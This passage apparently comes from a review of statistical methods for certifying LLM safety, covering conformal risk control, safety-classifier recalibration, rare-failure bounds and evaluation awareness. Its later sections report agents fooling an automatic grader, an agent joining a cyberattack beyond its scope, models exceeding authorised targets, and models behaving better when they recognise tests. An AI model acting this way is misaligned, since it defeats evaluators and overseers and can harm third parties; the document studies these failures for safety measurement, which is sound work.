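A cascade of models can also write the answers, with a cheap model going first and more expensive ones taking the questions it declines. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, divide an error limit for the whole cascade among its stages. Suppose the second stage accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong. Its own error rate is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the cascade's error rate over all 100 questions. Because at most one stage accepts each question,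 these contributions can be added across stages. The stages' own error rates can't be added this way because each has its own denominator.

Each stage gets a budget $\alpha_k$, and the budgets sum to $\alpha$. After fixing all thresholds, the company runs the cascade on $n$ fresh labelled questions for each stage and counts the $m$ wrong answers that the stage accepted. The stage passes if

$$\frac{m+1}{n+1}\le\alpha_k,$$

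and the cascade goes into use only if every stage passes. The expected share of questions with a wrong accepted answer is then at most $\alpha$, even if the stages tend to fail on the same questions.

Checking each stage separately shows which one is at fault, but leaves part of the error limit unused. Suppose a 5% limit is split equally among three stages and each stage is checked on 318 questions. Each stage may then accept four wrong answers, so the stages' observed contributions to the error rate can add up to at most 3.8%. A single check of the whole cascade on all 954 questions would allow 4.8%.

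The experiments are weak evidence that the method is useful. The main comparison uses a limit of 45%, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions, the cheapest model alone was wrong only 25% of the time. Also on MMLU, the method accepted 50 wrong answers out of 300, compared with 54 for a single check.

The loss also leaves out some errors. If every stage declines a question, the user still gets the most confident answer available, and the loss is zero even if that answer is wrong. As a result, a stricter variant of the cascade, which has no formal guarantee, had a reported risk of 9.3% on MMLU, although 13.3% of its final answers were wrong.

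### What an agent's final answer hides

An agent may look up a document, call a tool and then write an answer. If it found the wrong document, the answer can still look sound. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, write this as an equation. Let $A$ be 1 if the system accepts a run, $V$ be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and $U$ be 1 if an earlier step failed. The share of runs that the system accepts despite some failure is

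$$E[AV]+E[A(1-V)U].$$

A threshold calibrated on final answers controls only the first term. Suppose the company accepts all 100 runs, of which 5 end in a visibly wrong answer and 10 others rely on an outdated document. Calibration on final answers gives an estimated risk of 5%, but the risk of the whole run is 15%. If the document collection then gets worse but the answers stay equally fluent, the final-answer score doesn't change and the system accepts as many runs as before, so the second term grows undetected.

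*ToolChain-CRC* therefore scores every step from 0 to 1 and combines the scores $S_j$ into

$$S=1-\prod_j(1-S_j),$$

so three steps with a score of 0.1 each give 0.27. The loss is 1 if the system accepts a run in which any step failed. Conformal risk control then chooses the highest acceptable score. The steps within a run may depend on one another, but whole runs must be exchangeable, and the resulting limit applies to all runs, including those the system stops.

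The table gives the results, with a limit of 8%, after a shift that made retrieval or tools less reliable. In an intervention, the system declines, searches again, calls a safer tool or asks a person.

| Test | Risk, final answer only | Risk, whole run | Interventions, final answer only | Interventions, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated agent | 10.4% | 0.6% | 57% | 68% |
| Simulated agent, more tools | 10.4% | 0.3% | 75% | 85% |
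| Retrieval of supporting passages | 31.7% | About 0% | 45% | 69% |
| Retrieval, answer and check | 12.2% | 1.0% | 59% | 58% |

The last row is the most favourable because the risk fell without extra interventions. In the other rows, some of the improvement comes from stopping more runs, and risks below 1% under an 8% limit suggest that the system stopped many more than it had to. In the last test, the researchers also built in unsupported answers that look confident, the flaw that makes a final-answer score fail.

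A version of the method for drift gives more weight to old runs that resemble the current one. It performed about the same as a fixed threshold on the whole run, so most of the gain came from scoring the earlier steps. Its guarantee after drift is approximate and assumes that similar runs carry similar risks. In one test, the estimated allowance for drift and sampling error had a median of 0.675 on a scale from 0 to 1, too large to guarantee anything. Opoku and Banahene use this estimate as a warning that the calibration data no longer apply.

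### Answering only after proof

Kotte also calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. The models' error rates on the new data were 40% to 84%, and the limit was 10%. A fixed threshold broke the limit in 14 of 16 transfers. Adaptive conformal inference, which corrects the threshold after each error, did no better at any of seven step sizes. Withholding at least 33% to 82% of answers was unavoidable here, so no step size could have made the system both safe and talkative. (The printed update rule also lowers the threshold after too many errors, which releases more answers instead of fewer. If the experiments used that form, they are no fair test of the adaptive method.)

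A more cautious design starts by withholding every answer and uses a threshold only once a betting test has shown that its risk is below the limit. Kotte tested such a monitor, which closely resembles conformal selective acting, a method Khosravi and Huo published in 2026. It stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers. It did not do this simply by withholding every answer, since it answered 65% to 97% of questions on data where the limit was achievable.

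The monitor needs labels for withheld answers too. Without them, a system that withholds every answer gets no feedback on new questions, so it has to release its first answer without any. Kotte proves that under arbitrary shifts, any procedure that ever releases an answer can exceed its limit if it receives only the losses on released answers. To get full feedback, the company has to pay reviewers to check answers that no user receives.

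### Recalibrating safety classifiers

The company's screen has the same problem when its traffic changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested an automatic response to such changes on four classifiers that label prompts as safe or unsafe. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample. When the test detects a shift, the system reweights its calibration cases to resemble the new prompts and recalculates the threshold, without new labels.

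In 86.8% of 800 runs, the test raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without a change. With the shorter window, the average delay was 40 prompts. But the streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the test detected a change in the mix of prompts, not a fall in accuracy.

Recalibration mostly failed, with no visible sign. The model that estimates the weights uses the hundreds or thousands of numbers with which a classifier represents each text. For three of the four classifiers, it separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so every old case got the same minimum weight. Equal weights amount to no reweighting, but they gave an effective sample size of 300 out of 300, which an operator could have mistaken for a sign that recalibration had worked.

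Compressing the representations to 32 numbers helped on one kind of shift. For Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, it raised the share of cases in which the system's list of possible labels included the true one from 55.5% to 88.5%, against a target of 90%. Leong did not measure how often the list contained both "safe" and "unsafe". Such a list is always correct but gives the operator no information. The calibration cases were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the assumption behind the weights did not hold.

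The alarm can also flag harmless prompts. One classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a varied mix of them, including code and creative writing. The remedy is to recalibrate the alarm on representative traffic, which again requires knowing what ordinary traffic looks like.

### Who decides what is true

The most serious criticism of these guarantees is that they all treat the calibration labels as the truth, although software often supplies them. In the X-ray test by Quach and colleagues, a report was acceptable if a program extracted the same 14 labels from it as from a radiologist's report. Atabuzzaman and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to label claims as true or false for two of their three tasks, and a person who checked 372 claims agreed with 86% of the labels. If the same 14% disagreement held among the claims that the filter keeps, and every disagreement was over a false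 claim that GPT-5.4 had labelled true, 24% of the kept claims could be false under a guaranteed limit of 10%, and no threshold could guarantee that limit.

Mohri and Hashimoto reply that their guarantee holds for any definition of truth, whether an expert or an automatic fact-checker applies it. This is correct, but if GPT-5.4 does the checking, the guarantee becomes "at most 10% false according to GPT-5.4". They labelled the answers in their own tests by hand, after finding extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. Labelling by hand is partly why they had only 50 answers per test.

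A company can instead have people check a sample of the answers the judge passed and tighten the limit accordingly. If they find that wrong answers the judge missed make up 3% of the answers given, the company has to calibrate to 7% to keep its promise of 10%. In the trivia example above, the share of questions it could answer would drop from 22% to about 14%.

The other difficulty is that questions and answers change over time, so this month's are not exchangeable with last spring's. Opoku and Banahene concede that after a drift, no method can certify the same risk without an assumption that links the old data to the new. They recommend having the system decline more often, collecting new runs or sending cases to people.

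The company can also calibrate on recent answers only, but the sample is then smaller. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, 300 answers from the past month can contain at most 8 errors, or 2.7%, compared with 3.8% for 1,000 answers. The chatbot has to withhold more answers to meet this stricter requirement.

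## 2025 to 2026: Bounding failures too rare to observe

A 5% limit suits ordinary mistakes but is far too loose for some failures. The chatbot gives hundreds of thousands of answers a day. If one in 100,000 explained how to make a nerve agent, the chatbot would give several such explanations a day, but a test of 1,000 answers would find none 99% of the time. The company needs to know what it can conclude from a test that finds no failures.

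### The rule of three

If each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. As with any exact binomial bound, the 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p_U)^n=0.05,\qquad p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

So 1,000 clean trials leave a failure rate of 0.3% possible, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications.

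A reported rate of zero therefore means little without the number of trials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. If the test had 100 cases, Astra's true rate could be as high as 3%, and if it had 10,000, as high as 0.03%. Either rate would be a large improvement on 48% but could still be too high for a model with millions of users.

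The bounds for different kinds of failure should not be added. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining them makes the estimate more pessimistic. Suppose 1,000 trials show none of ten kinds of failure. Adding the ten bounds of 0.3% gives 3%, but the trials contained no failure of any kind, so the bound on the total is still 0.3%.

### Miles without a death

The best-known calculation of this type is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), which started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a rate would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that their rate is 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of success, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500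 years for the same fleet. Google's self-driving fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by the time of the report.

That fleet became Waymo, which reported more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. This is close to the 275 million that RAND's calculation requires if there are no deaths, but there has been at least one. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, was hit by another car and died. RAND's calculation counts deaths regardless of fault, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Waymo added 50 million miles in the spring quarter, and at that pace the 11 billion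 would take more than 50 years.

More common outcomes are much easier to assess. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), independently found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. This is strong evidence about injuries, but it suggests that deaths are also rarer only if deaths fall along with injuries. The institute adds that companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

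The mileage argument also assumes that the car stays the same. Waymo combines the miles from successive software versions because separating them would leave too little data for each. A strict count would start again with every update. Chatbots change often too, but the company's chatbot gives 3 million answers in a week or two. The hard part for the company is getting them checked.

### Aiming the tests at dangerous requests

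Importance sampling saves trials by testing dangerous cases more often than they occur in use, then correcting for this with the importance weights described earlier. Each result's weight is the case's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test.

Suppose one request in 10,000 concerns chemical weapons, and the company believes that the chatbot can give out a recipe only in response to these requests. It tests 3,000 of them and sees no failure, so the failure rate among these requests is at most 0.1%. Each has a weight of 1/10,000, so the rate over all traffic is at most one in 10 million. A random sample of the traffic would have needed 30 million clean trials to show this.

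The saving depends entirely on that belief. If the chatbot also gives out a recipe in one of every 100,000 answers to innocent-looking questions, such as ones about pesticides, the true rate is at least 100 times the bound, and the test never includes a question that could reveal it. If the company moves half of its tests to ordinary traffic as a precaution, the 1,500 clean trials there still leave a failure rate of 0.2% possible, so the bound on the total rises to about 0.2%. Importance sampling helps measure a danger the company already knows about, but it does little to rule out others.

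Methods for language models have further restrictions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that most consider only specific features of the output, vary the randomness of the answers to a fixed prompt, or need access to the model's internal workings. A company that rents a model usually lacks that access.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test without failures may still contain near misses, such as a request that the model would comply with once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a request's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure it by sending the request repeatedly, or by computing the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

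The method forecasts how high these probabilities will be among the rarest requests:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each test request and convert it to a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
2. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of requests that score above $\psi$. For a broad class of distributions, $\ln S(\psi)$ is close to a straight line, $a\psi+b$, at the highest scores.
3. Fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to requests too rare to appear there.

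This makes $-\ln p$ for the most dangerous request in $n$ shrink as a power of $n$. Here is an example in which it halves with every tenfold increase:

| How rare the request is | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 9 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 55 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 7 | Forecast |

Sending each of 1,000 requests once would almost certainly reveal no failures, yet the forecast is alarming. The forecast is also sensitive to the measurements. If the second figure were 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 3,000, the last figure would be 1 in 17.

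Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% come from the same forecasts, the other 28% were typically wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. The forecasts were too low, and so understated the risk, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

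Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many wordings. In a smaller test that accepted any answer containing a telltale keyword, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

The largest extrapolation in the experiments was about a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of requests, which is possible but unproven. They also assume that requests in the test and in use come from the same distribution. Even if they do, the line can miss a rare trick that always works. If one request in a million uses the trick, the ten highest scores among 1,000 ordinary requests contain no sign of it.

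### Using prior evidence cautiously

Companies usually have some reason to trust a system before they test it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a critic of RAND's calculation points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, and asks how much test driving adds to the confidence that those precautions justify. Bayesian methods can answer this by combining a prior distribution for the failure rate with the test results.

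When no failures have been observed, the bound depends heavily on the choice of prior. Two standard priors, both meant to express ignorance, give 95% bounds of about $3/n$ and $1.9/n$. A conservative Bayesian bound doesn't require a full prior distribution. The engineers state one belief, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with it.

Suppose they are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ = one in 10 million, and the company wants to claim that it is at most $b$ = one in a million. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at $\varepsilon$ and 10% just above $b$. With $\theta$ for the 90%, the confidence in the claim after $n$ clean trials is at least

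$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

This reaches 95% after about 830,000 clean trials instead of 3 million. If the engineers are only 50% sure, it takes 3.3 million, so the prior saves no trials. If they are 90% sure only that the rate is at most one in a million, no number of clean trials raises the guaranteed confidence above 90%, because the rate might be so close to the limit that clean trials cannot show which side it is on.

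The method's assumptions are all conservative except the 90%, which is a judgement. If the evidence justified only 50%, the confidence after 830,000 clean trials would be 68%, not 95%. A company that has spent years on a product is likely to choose a higher figure than the evidence justifies.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that conservative upper bounds may lead to poor decisions later. Suppose an old model has failed once in a million trials and a new one has not failed in 10,000. A company that compared the old model's observed rate with the new model's upper bound of 3 in 10,000 would keep the old model, even if the new one was safer.

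### When agents fail together

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent. AI agents that work together may break this assumption, because one agent's cheating can lead others to cheat.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 agents in teams of ten and none cheats. Suppose also that an agent has a 44% chance of cheating if a given teammate cheats, and a 2% chance if that teammate is honest. The correlation $\rho$ between any two teammates is then 0.44 − 0.02 = 0.42. By the reasoning behind clustered standard errors, the effective number of trials with teams of size $m$ is

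$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{1{,}000}{1+9\times0.42}\approx209.$$

The rule of three then gives 1.4% instead of 0.3%. The 1.4% is approximate because the formula corrects a variance, not the chance of seeing no failures. A strict bound treats each team as one trial, so if 100 teams have no failures, the rate could still be as high as 3%.

The effect is much stronger in larger groups. Suppose one agent in 10,000 cheats on average. If the agents are independent, a test of 30,000 agents has a 95% chance of including at least one that cheats. If they work in swarms of 256 and each swarm either cheats as a whole or not at all, the same test contains only 117 swarms and has about a 1% chance of including one that cheats.

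Real swarms can come close to this. tbreak reports that a group of agents solved 37 mathematics problems honestly. One agent's trick for fooling the automatic grader then spread through a shared library and helped to clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. Those 34 results amount to little more than one observation. About 24% of the agents objected to the trick but could not stop it. Redwood Research quotes an agent involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agent noted that the action was outside its intended scope, then reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

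The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strongly such behaviour spreads. In one incident, the agents that found a shared message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. The cause matters for prevention, but agents' failures occur together whether they copy one another or all react to the same impossible task. Both cases weaken the bound, so the company should count separate runs instead of agents.

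### When the model recognises the test

The bounds also assume that test cases are exchangeable with real ones. A model can break this assumption if it notices it is being tested and behaves differently. *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble* (Tangermann) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its tests and then generally behaved "unusually well". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra.

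Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share $a$ of the test cases. Only the other $(1-a)n$ cases reveal how it behaves when it believes a request is real, so the bound on its failure rate there is

$$\frac{3}{(1-a)\,n}.$$

If $a$ is 50%, the bound doubles. If $a$ is 99%, 3 million clean tests count as only 30,000, and a failure rate of one in 10,000 remains possible. If the model recognises every test, the bound is useless however large $n$ is. More tests of the same kind cannot fix this, because they only reduce uncertainty about how the model behaves in tests, and the company wants to know how it behaves in use.

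Nobody can measure $a$ reliably, either. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that GPT-6 Astra recognised one contrived scenario as a test in at least 50% of runs, because it wrote about how it would be graded in that many. The model may also recognise tests without writing so, the post adds, so the written signs give only a rough minimum. If a model recognises a test, there is no longer a statistical reason to assume that it would behave the same in real use, though this does not prove that it would behave worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

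More realistic tests would lower $a$. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage. Real requests are harder than invented ones to distinguish from actual use, but an agent also needs websites, files and tools to act on, and it may notice if these are simulated. Users may also change their requests once they learn what a new model can do.

Random audits of real traffic avoid the problem. If the company picks answers at random after the model has given them, the model cannot behave better only on the audited ones. The audited answers are therefore exchangeable with the unaudited answers from the same period, even if signs of monitoring change how the model behaves.

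Auditing enough answers requires a machine judge. Suppose the judge reads 3 million answers and flags 0.1% of them, and people read those 3,000 and find no real failures. If the judge catches 80% of failures, the answers count as 2.4 million trials without a failure, and the failure rate is at most 1.25 in a million, provided that failures are independent. However, the company has to measure the judge's catch rate on known examples, and a new kind of failure may get past both the judge and the model's other safeguards.

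Audits also find failures only after users have received the answers. The company can limit the harm by first releasing a new model to 1% of its users, but then evidence accumulates slowly. At 3,000 answers a day, a month without failures gives 90,000 trials, enough to show that the failure rate is below one in 30,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would take almost three years without failures.
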